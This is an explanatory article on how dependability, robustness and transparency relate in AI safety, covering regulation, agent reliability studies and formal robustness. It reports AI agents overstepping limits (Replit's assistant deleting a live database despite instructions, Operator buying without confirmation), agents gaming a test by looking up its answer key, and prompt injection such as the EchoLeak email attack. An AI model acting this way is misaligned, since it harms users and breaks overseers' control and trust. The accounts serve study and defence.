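# Dependability, Robustness and Transparency in AI Safety, and How They Affect One Another

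## Background: the language of failure and how the three terms came together

Dependability, robustness and transparency are properties that engineers, researchers and regulators look for in artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A system is dependable if its failures are no more frequent or severe than is acceptable. It is robust if its performance holds up when its inputs or surroundings change in some stated way. It is transparent to the extent that a given person can find out what it does, how it works and how its developers made it. Writing on AI safety often groups the three together, as though a developer could improve each one separately and add up the gains, but the terms have different histories. Dependability comes from fault-tolerant computing, and the engineers who defined it treated robustness as a special case of it and left transparency out.

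### Faults, errors and failures

In 1980, two professional bodies for computing formed a joint committee to settle what engineers meant by words such as "fault" and "failure". A few years later, the French computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie chose "dependability" as the umbrella term. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004, gave the vocabulary its standard form as a chain. A fault causes an error, which is a wrong internal state, and the error leads to a failure, which is the wrong behaviour that users encounter.

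Suppose an online shop promises delivery one month after purchase. The programmer wrote a line of code that finds the delivery month by adding one to the number of the current month, but forgot that December has to wrap round to January. That line is the fault. It lies dormant from January to November, because the result is always between 2 and 12. On 1 December the program stores a delivery month of 13, and the system now contains an error. If the customer is collecting the goods in person, the program never uses the date and nobody notices. If the customer wants delivery, the order confirmation shows a date that does not exist, which is a failure. The warehouse's scheduling program then receives the same date, so the shop's failure becomes a fault for the warehouse.

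To call any of this wrong, we need a specification, which states what counts as correct behaviour. Specifications can be faulty too. Suppose that the programmer repairs the December line, but the shop also sells to islands where the boat takes six weeks. The program now meets its specification but still gives island customers a false promise. Avižienis and colleagues also count this as a failure, because they judge a system by its purpose as well as its specification. They accept that, as a result, some failures are open to dispute and people may recognise them only by their consequences.

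Dependability, in this scheme, covers five attributes: availability (the system is ready when needed), reliability (it keeps working correctly), safety (it causes no catastrophe), integrity (nobody alters it improperly) and maintainability (people can repair and change it). Robustness is a secondary attribute, which Avižienis and colleagues define as "dependability with respect to external faults". An external fault can do harm only if the system has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one take effect. For example, a customer who pastes a million characters into the shop's address box crashes the program only if the programmer forgot to limit the length.

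Transparency is not one of the attributes of dependability. If it has a place in the scheme, it is among the means of achieving dependability, which are preventing, tolerating, removing and forecasting faults. Removing and forecasting faults are partly meant to justify people's confidence in a system. That justification is essential under an older definition, which Avižienis and colleagues keep alongside the newer one, that a dependable system is one people can justifiably trust. The definition does not specify how much people must see inside a system before their trust is justified. The attributes can also conflict, and Avižienis and colleagues name availability and safety as one such pair. For example, a train that stops at every doubtful signal is safer but less available.

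### Models that learn from data

The shop's fault was in a line of code that a programmer could find and rewrite. A model produced by machine learning has no such line, because it is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which a training program sets using examples.

A model that sorts photographs of road signs takes the brightness of each pixel, as a number between 0 and 1, and outputs a probability for each kind of sign. Its parameters start at random values, so its first answers are useless. For each labelled photograph, the training program computes the loss, a single number that is large when the answer is bad. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right label. If the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a stop sign, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1,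 it is about 2.3. The program then computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise or fall with a slight change in each parameter. It moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over all the photographs, usually many times.

The same calculation works on the input. The input gradient gives the effect of making each pixel slightly brighter or darker, and an attacker can use it to build an adversarial example, an input deliberately and slightly changed so that the model gets it wrong. The effects of these tiny changes add up. If a simplified model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of size 0.1 and sums the results, shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction changes the total by 10. A person comparing the two pictures would probably see no difference.

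The usual defence is adversarial training. For each photograph, the training program first searches for the small alteration that raises the loss most, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered version. Because of the search, each training step needs several gradient calculations instead of one. The developer also has to decide in advance which alterations count as small.

Models also go wrong without an attacker. If all the training photographs show signs in daylight and the car drives through snow at night, there is a distribution shift, a difference between the data the model learned from and the data it receives in use.

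The older vocabulary fits part of this well. An adversarial photograph is an external fault that exploits a vulnerability, and snow is an external fault without malice. The internal fault is harder to identify. For Avižienis and colleagues, a fault is whatever people judge or suppose to be the cause of an error. Any programmer would blame the same line in the shop's code, but with the road-sign model, one engineer might blame the choice of photographs, another the loss, and another a pattern spread across thousands of parameters. The specification is also hard to find, because nobody writes down in full what makes a picture a picture of a stop sign. Developers use labelled examples and the loss instead, and a model can reach a low loss by a rule they never wanted. If most of the stop signs in the collection stood on one street, the model may do as well by recognising the houses behind them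 as by recognising the signs.

Language models learn from text by the same method. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a document, and further training turns the predictor into an assistant. A language model agent can also act. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, defines such an agent as at least one generative model combined with software that equips it with tools. The agent may run commands or send messages, and the result of each action feeds into the next, so an early error can affect many later steps before anyone sees a failure. An agent's specification is also partly unwritten. The guidance counts it as a "control incident" when an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise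 its operator's policies, including policies the operator left implicit.

### How safety frameworks group the terms

Engineers can validate an aircraft's control system and show that its chance of failure is extremely low. No comparable guarantee exists for modern machine learning. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), starts from this contrast. The series divides the field's problems into robustness, assurance and specification, following a division that safety researchers at the AI company DeepMind set out in 2018. Robustness keeps a system within safe limits in unfamiliar settings. Assurance lets human operators analyse and understand the system, and includes most of what others call transparency. Specification means making the system's behaviour match the designer's intentions, which is broader than the engineers'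 use of the word for a "statement of correct behaviour". In this scheme, the three parts together make up safety, and dependability does not appear.

European policy divides the terms differently. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including "technical robustness and safety" and, separately, "transparency". The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, also separates them in its rules for high-risk systems. *Article 15* requires such systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. *Article 13* requires them to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

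The Act's robustness and transparency duties overlap in the instructions for use, where providers must state the level of robustness that they tested and that deployers can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Transparency in this sense is largely disclosure about the system's performance. Providers need to describe the system's capacity to explain its own outputs only "where applicable". Article 50 adds a different kind of transparency duty, which the European Commission describes as applying from 2 August 2026. Among other things, people must be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system, which does not require explaining how the system works.

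Neither Article 13 nor Article 15 applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the wording of both articles but delayed their start because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

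In the United States, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary framework for managing AI risk, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Three concern how the system performs: it should be "valid and reliable", safe, and secure enough to withstand attacks and recover from mishaps. Two concern what people can learn about the system and who answers for it. NIST pairs transparency with accountability in one, and explainability with interpretability in the other. The remaining two are protection of privacy and fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias in check. NIST includes robustness, along with accuracy, under "valid and reliable" rather than listing it separately, and draws "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics. It draws transparency and accountability as a vertical box beside the others because they bear on all of them.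 NIST also distinguishes transparency, which can show what happened in a system, from explainability, which can show how the system reached a decision, and interpretability, which can show why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user.

NIST is now replacing the parent document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). A July 2025 White House plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December NIST (2026) released a draft successor, *SI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, for public comment. SI stands for "super intelligence".

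| Framework | Where robustness belongs | Where transparency belongs | Where dependability belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avižienis and colleagues | Inside dependability, as its special case for external faults | Absent | The umbrella term |
| CSET | One of three parts of AI safety | Inside assurance, another part of AI safety | Absent; safety is the umbrella |
| EU expert group, 2019 | Joined with safety in one requirement | A separate requirement | Absent; trustworthiness is the umbrella |
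| EU AI Act | Article 15, beside accuracy and cybersecurity | Article 13, which includes disclosure of robustness | Absent |
| NIST | Inside "valid and reliable" | Joined with accountability, across all other characteristics | Absent; trustworthiness is the umbrella |

The word "robustness" means different things from row to row. Suppose a vandal puts a sticker on a stop sign and a car's model reads it as a speed limit. Dependability engineers would call this a robustness problem, since the sticker is an external fault, and CSET likewise covers adversarial examples in its brief on robustness. The AI Act names adversarial examples under cybersecurity, and NIST mentions them under security. In the Act, robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise inside the system, and providers may achieve it with backups and fail-safe plans. The distinction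 between robustness and cybersecurity matters legally because the European Union's amending law deems certain systems to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they satisfy conditions in a separate law on the security of digital products, but has no equivalent rule for robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects, which they thought scholars had neglected.

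The frameworks also differ in how far they expect the properties to conflict, and NIST is the most explicit about this. It warns that addressing each characteristic separately will not make a system trustworthy, and it gives examples of tension between accuracy and robustness, accuracy and interpretability, and interpretability and privacy. It does not discuss a conflict between robustness and transparency. It notes that a transparent system may still be inaccurate or insecure, but that it is hard to find out whether an opaque system is accurate or secure.

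These lists therefore give no clear guidance to a developer who can fund only one improvement. If dependability, robustness and transparency are names for the same thing, the developer can work on any of them. If they are parts of one thing, each needs its own work, and the gains should add up. But if they can conflict, improving one may weaken another.

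## What counts as dependability in a machine learning system

Engineers defined dependability through five attributes for systems whose designers had decided what each part should do. All five still apply to a model trained from data, but each becomes harder to measure. For example, an airline might put a language model agent in charge of customer service, where it reads messages, looks up bookings, changes flights and issues refunds.

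### The five attributes, applied to an agent

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reviews the classical definition of reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Ordinary software usually gives the same result for the same input, but the airline's agent may approve a refund on Monday and refuse an identical one on Tuesday. Language models normally pick each next word partly at random, and even with that randomness switched off, rounding errors and server load can change an answer. The airline therefore needs to know how often the agent gets the same request right, as well as how many kinds of request it can handle.

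Operators usually track availability as the share of time their servers respond. This measure excludes a kind of outage in which the model responds promptly and fluently but is wrong, which customers may notice before the operator does.

An intruder could breach the agent's integrity by tampering with its parameters or training data. They could also hide an instruction in a web page or message that the agent reads while working, an attack called prompt injection that doesn't require changing any files.

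Maintainability suffers most when behaviour is learned rather than programmed. A programmer can rewrite one faulty line without changing the rest of the program, but a developer who retrains a model to stop one kind of mistaken refund also adjusts parameters that its other tasks use, so all of those tasks need testing again. Rabanser and colleagues warn that even a small change to an agent's prompt can alter its behaviour. The airline may not control when the model changes, because the model's supplier decides when to release updates.

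Safety, the absence of catastrophe, is partly separate from doing the task correctly. In one of Rabanser and colleagues' examples, an agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. Nobody is harmed, because the caller happens to be the account holder, but a thief who guessed a reference could change someone else's booking in the same way.

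### Deciding what counts as a failure

The airline can't measure any of these attributes unless it can recognise a failure. Rabanser and colleagues list three things that the classical definition of reliability assumes and that language model agents lack. The first is a clear notion of failure, since an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. The second is an operational profile, meaning a known distribution of the demands the system will meet; an agent may meet web pages and requests that nobody listed at design time. The third is fixed operating conditions, since the software, data and users around an agent keep changing. For these reasons they call their own measurements a "working operationalization" and do not claim to have redefined reliability.

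Finding the fault behind a failure is harder still. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket, the airline refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told him. The failure is clear because the chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's written policy. The fault could be the model's training, the lack of a link to the policy page, or the decision to let a chatbot answer policy questions, and each would need a different repair.

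Researchers who test agents make up for the missing specification by writing an answer key, but the key can be wrong too. τ-bench, a widely used test that simulates customer service, includes 50 airline tasks. An outside team found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, the agents' accuracy rose significantly, and so did the match between their confidence and their results. On the faulty tasks, agents that were confident and correct had been marked down for overconfidence.

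On GAIA, a test of general assistance that includes web research, some agents found the answers on sites that host copies of the test. The agents' software also gave them access to a folder containing the answer key. If the specification only requires answers that match the key, an agent that looks them up has met it. The researchers closed these loopholes before producing their final results.

### Three bugs outside the model

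Some faults in an AI service don't come from learning. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in the software that runs the company's Claude models. The bugs made the models give worse answers in August and early September 2025 but didn't affect their parameters.

- On 5 August, some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model began going to servers configured for an upcoming version that could take in much longer documents. The bug at first affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent more requests the wrong way, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again.
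- On 25 August, a misconfiguration on one type of server caused the models to give high probability to words that should almost never appear. Some users who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.
- The remaining bug had lain dormant. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the system occasionally discarded the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code that selects words, believed that they had removed the root cause, and took the workaround out. It had been hiding a separate bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

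Availability fell considerably if it means readiness to give a correct answer. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Availability as usually measured hardly fell, because the servers kept responding.

The episode was mainly a failure of maintainability. The routing bug lasted 30 days before engineers deployed a fix. The repairs were fairly simple, and for the other two bugs they mostly meant undoing recent changes. Most of the delay came from detection. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. That ability normally makes a system more dependable, but here it helped hide a fault from engineers. According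 to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, the company had countermeasures in place for all three bugs by 12 September and closed the case on 17 September. It has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run tests continuously on the live service.

Anthropic requires a model to give answers of the same quality on every type of hardware, so its engineers could compare a faulty server with a working one. But when the fault is in the model's parameters, engineers have no correct copy of the model to compare it with.

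### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure the part of dependability that comes from the agent itself. They left out availability and maintainability, which depend mostly on the surrounding infrastructure, and called the rest "reliability". They took four dimensions of reliability from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Consistency means that the agent does the same thing under the same conditions, and robustness means that it keeps performing well when conditions change. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it will succeed. Safety, in their narrow sense, means that its failures do limited harm.

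They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on GAIA's 165 tasks and the 26 sound airline tasks in τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the randomness setting at zero where the model had one. The researchers then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with simulated faults such as time-outs in a fifth of calls to outside tools, and with format changes such as "2:00 PM" in place of "14:00". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the records for broken rules.

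The table gives the range of scores for the 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public results page. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action | 0.77–0.90 |
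| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take those actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether runs use similar time, money and computing | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy kept when formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
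| Predictability | Calibration | Whether, for example, 80% confidence goes with 80% success | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur | 0.39–0.88 |

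Outcome consistency is the average, over all tasks, of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on a task. The formula comes from the variance of pass-or-fail results, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

An agent that succeeds on 8 of 10 runs of a task scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. An agent that succeeds on 2 of 10 scores (0.4 − 1)², which is also 0.36. One that always fails scores 1, the maximum, so a consistent agent is not necessarily accurate. Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. The first always handles the same six of ten kinds of request and always fails at the other four, so it scores 1. The second has a 60% chance of success on every request, so it scores 0.04. The airline could send the four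 kinds of request that the first agent fails at to its staff, but it couldn't tell which requests to hold back from the second.

The study's preprint used a different formula, which mistakenly gave a score of 0 to any task on which the five runs disagreed at all. Four readers independently pointed this out, and the final version corrects it. Under the new formula, a single failure in five runs still lowers a task's score from 1 to 0.36.

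Discrimination needs separate attention because a well-calibrated agent can still give its user no warning of failure. Suppose an agent reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help anyone find the failures. A second agent also succeeds on 70% of tasks, but reports 95% confidence on its successes and 30% on its failures. Its calibration score is lower, at about 0.88, but a user could tell its successes from its failures by the confidence it reports. The Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, is 0.97 for the second agent and 0.79 for the first.

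Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Across runs, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but vary the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, though Rabanser and colleagues caution that they tried only a narrow set of disturbances. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead an agent to a different web search. Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, and Anthropic's did best. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has stagnated or worsened. On the tracker, the most accurate agent, with 80% accuracy, scored only 0.54 for discrimination, where chance would give 0.5.

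Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score, which is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They argue that the worst harms are rare, and that an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Princeton's *Methodology* adds that safety concerns broken rules, not how reliably an agent performs its tasks.

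The separate safety score has a similar weakness. It multiplies how often violations occur by how severe they are and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor violation, with a severity of 0.25, in 4% of tasks. An airline would have to look at compliance and harm separately to tell the two agents apart.

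The study covers natural variation and accidental faults, but not deliberate attacks. An attacker looks for the wording that does the most damage, and an average over five harmless rewordings gives little idea of how the agent would respond to it. Rabanser and colleagues regard attacks as relevant to all four dimensions, but say that defining realistic threats to agents with tools and memory is still an open problem. A robustness score of 1.00 for faults therefore means that the agent withstood time-outs and error messages, and isn't evidence of how it would respond to an attack.

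### Capability and dependability

Rabanser and colleagues' main conclusion is that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost nonexistent on GAIA. The models they added for the final version, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones. But the Princeton researchers found those two no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The study does not cover the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

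The gap is real, but the scoring probably exaggerates it because weak agents receive credit for failing consistently. The least accurate agent on the tracker, which succeeded 16.7% of the time, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than that of an agent with 71.1% accuracy. Robustness scores were also already close to their maximum, which left little room for improvement. The six agents with the highest overall reliability are also the six most accurate. The results support the view that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, with large differences between dimensions, but they do not show that the two are unrelated.

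Two agents that are equally accurate, but not perfect, can differ greatly in how easy they are to use safely. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, but point out that agents remain far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep devising harder ones. More consistency is not always better. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use.

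Measures of capability often allow a high rate of failure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time humans typically take for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails at half of the tasks that typically take humans 27 hours. The 50% figure also does not distinguish a model that always solves the same half of the tasks from one that solves each task half the time.

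A dependable system needs a success rate much higher than 50%. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it does not report a 99% horizon because an accurate figure would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends, it expects the 99% horizon to do the same. If so, the length of task that people can safely delegate is growing about as fast as the headline 50% horizon. But METR (2026) also notes that its 80% estimate is not fully independent of its 50% estimate. Both come from one curve with two adjustable numbers, which cannot fit the top and bottom of the success range separately.

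Even if the horizons at different success rates follow the same trend, their lengths could differ greatly. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and an 80% horizon one-fifth as long. If success follows a logistic curve against the logarithm of task length, the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or roughly eight minutes. The real figure could be higher or lower, because there is little data at that end of the curve.

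Tests of factual knowledge show a sharper split between capability and dependability. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience that records how many questions a model answers correctly. It also records the hallucination rate, which is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy but reported that the model had a hallucination rate of 59%.

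This rate affects how far a user can trust a model's answers, even when accuracy is the same. If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers and declines to answer the other 16 questions, so around 71% of the answers the user receives are right. The one with a rate of 4% gives one or two wrong answers, so about 97% of its answers are right. For most purposes, only the second model could be used without a fact-checker.

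A low rate is not enough to make a model dependable, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, has the lowest rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 67%. How much each quality matters depends on the use, but anyone who publishes a single ranking has to choose how to weight them. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in the latest version of its general index, and the avoidance of wrong answers 5%.

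### Reliable parts and unsafe systems

The airline's service could be unsafe even if its agent scored well on all of these measures, according to researchers in system safety, the field that studies accidents in complex systems. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, regards confusing reliability with safety as one of its most persistent mistakes. A single component, such as a model, can be reliable, but safety is a property of the whole system in use, including the people who operate it and the rules they follow.

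*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies Leveson's argument to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by 96 experts published the same year. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, objects that the survey treats safety mainly as preventing bad outputs from models. Dobbe argues that high reliability is not sufficient for safety, because a facial recognition system can work perfectly and still help a malicious user persecute a minority. It is also not necessary, because AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but pilots receive updated measurements and are trained for sudden changes, so a wrong forecast rarely leads to danger.

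Reliable parts can cause harm even without misuse. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses accidents in which no component fails. (AUC, the area under a curve, is a common measure of a model's performance.) One example is a model that American healthcare providers used to select patients for extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's past treatment as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly could have made this error. The fault was in the specification, so testing the model against that specification would not have found it.

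Kroll and colleagues conclude that good benchmark results, including those for fairness, alignment or robustness, are necessary for responsible design but do not establish safety. They compare AI developers' reliance on such results with Boeing's case for a new subsystem in the 737 MAX-8. Boeing cited the subsystem's successful record in a military tanker, but the MAX-8 version differed in important ways that the company did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

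A defender of model-centred work can reply that Leveson's argument does not yet apply to AI. By Dobbe's account, Leveson accepts that reliability was a good proxy for safety when most accidents came from failed components, but holds that it no longer is for modern engineered systems. Reliability may still be a good proxy for safety in AI. Dobbe calls the reliability of models "a gaping open issue", and several well-known incidents that Rabanser and colleagues describe began with a model's mistake. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. As long as models make such mistakes, making them more reliable should prevent many accidents.

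The reply is a good reason to improve models, although a few publicised incidents cannot show what share of AI accidents begin this way. It is a weaker reason to treat a model's reliability as evidence that a system is safe. Replit's assistant could delete the database only because it had permission to. Without that permission, the system would have been safer even with the same unreliable model.

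Better reliability can also lead people to remove other protections. Rabanser and colleagues observe that programming assistants spread widely despite their errors because a person usually reviews the work before it takes effect. Suppose the airline's agent mishandles 10% of refunds and a reviewer catches nine of every ten mistakes, so that 1% of refunds go wrong. A new model halves the agent's error rate to 5%, and the airline decides it no longer needs the reviewer. The share of refunds that go wrong then rises from 1% to 5%.

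## What robustness and transparency are, and how they differ

Suppose a lender uses a very small model to decide on loans. The model computes the score 3a − 4b, where a is the applicant's yearly income and b is their existing debts, both in units of £10,000. The lender approves the loan if the score is above zero. An applicant who earns £20,000 and owes £10,000 has a = 2 and b = 1, so the score is 2 and the lender approves the loan. The model's robustness depends on how easily that decision would change if the figures were slightly different, while its transparency depends on who can find out how the model reached the decision.

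### Robust to what

A complete claim that a model is "robust" states what must stay stable, under which change, over what range of changes, and within what tolerance. Without these details, a buyer learns little from the word. For example, the lender might claim that its decision stays the same, without exception, when errors in the paperwork shift income and debts by up to £2,000 each. Changing one part of the claim can change whether it is true. If the lender multiplied both weights by ten, every applicant would get the same decision as before, and the decisions would be just as stable. But the score would move ten times as far for the same error, which would matter if the lender also used it to set interest rates.

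Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and Trustworthiness in AI*, quotes a definition of robustness as "the relative stability of a robustness target" when something else changes in a specific way. Hornischer adds that AI researchers, when they define the word at all, usually mean immunity to distribution shift. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, summarised 380 papers and concluded that the concept is ill-defined.

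Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021) argue in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* that a robust model does not have to be correct. By their definition, a model that gives every input the same answer is always maximally robust, because no change to the input affects the answer. A lender's model that approved every applicant would therefore be perfectly robust, even though it would approve people who could not repay their loans.

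*Robustness and Generalization* (2010) proves that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust". Here, robustness means that the average loss stays stable as the algorithm moves from its training examples to new ones. An algorithm that does equally badly on both also generalises in this sense, so the result is consistent with the work discussed above, which also holds that stability alone does not make a model good.

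Stability becomes useful when the model is already mostly right. Tibo and colleagues prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy on disturbed inputs. If a model is right on 90% of ordinary inputs, and a disturbance changes the true answer in 1% of cases and the model's answer in 5%, then the model is right on at least 90 − 1 − 5 = 84% of the disturbed inputs.

### How far a decision is from changing

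Under the most common formal definition, a model f is robust at a single input x if every input x′ within a chosen distance ε of x gets the same output as x, so that f(x′) = f(x).

For the lender's applicant at (2, 1), we can work out the largest ε exactly. If we measure distance in a straight line, the score falls fastest when income falls and debts rise in proportion to their weights. A step of length 1 in that direction lowers the score by √(3² + 4²) = 5. The score is 2, so the decision flips after a step of 2/5 = 0.4. The nearest refusal is at a = 1.76 and b = 1.32, where 3a and 4b both equal 5.28 and the score is zero.

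Other measures of distance give different answers. If each input may move by up to the same amount t, the worst case is a fall of t in income and a rise of t in debts, which lowers the score by 3t + 4t. The decision flips when 7t = 2, so t is 2/7, or about 0.29, which is a little under £2,900 on each figure. Tocchetti and colleagues list another measure that counts how many inputs change, regardless of how much. Here, changing one input is enough, since an extra £5,000 of debt brings the score to zero.

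The distance also depends on the units. If the lender recorded debts in thousands of pounds, the same model would be 3a − 0.4b and the applicant would be at (2, 10). Every decision would stay the same, but the straight-line distance to refusal would be about 0.66 instead of 0.4. Two models' distances are comparable only if the models use the same inputs on the same scale.

These distances describe the worst case, and random changes are much less likely to overturn the approval. About 95% of all changes of length up to 0.5 leave the loan approved, although an attacker who could choose the change would always succeed. The gap between random and chosen changes widens as the number of inputs grows. In the earlier example with 10,000 pixels, tiny shifts in the harmful direction changed the total by 10. If each pixel moves by the same amount but up or down at random, most of the effects cancel,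 and the total typically changes by about 0.1. A model can therefore be robust to random noise and still be vulnerable to an attacker.

Tibo and colleagues describe both kinds of robustness using the probability, for each input, that a random change to it doesn't change the model's answer. Averaging these probabilities gives robustness to noise. Counting only the inputs whose probability is exactly 1 gives robustness to an attacker, who needs only one change that works.

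### Attacks, natural changes and changes to an agent's surroundings

Researchers usually separate deliberate attacks from natural changes, such as grainy photographs taken in poor light or images from a hospital that supplied no training data. Tocchetti and colleagues give an example of each. In the deliberate attack, stickers on the ground caused errors in Tesla's Autopilot. In the natural case, Tesla's Full Self-Driving software mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light.

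Natural changes in its inputs can make a model much less accurate. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which a large image classifier was right on 86.2% of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, but on only 68.6% on average across five collections whose images differ from ImageNet's. Its developers then averaged its parameters with those it had before its final round of training. Accuracy rose to 87.1% on ImageNet and to 77.4% on the other five collections.

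An agent also has to cope with failing tools, reworded instructions and whatever it reads while working. In the Princeton tests described earlier, reworded instructions caused agents more trouble than failing tools did. These changes were accidental, but an attacker can use the same routes. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, cite EchoLeak, a prompt injection vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched by Microsoft. A specially written email could lead the assistant to expose private data without the user clicking on anything.

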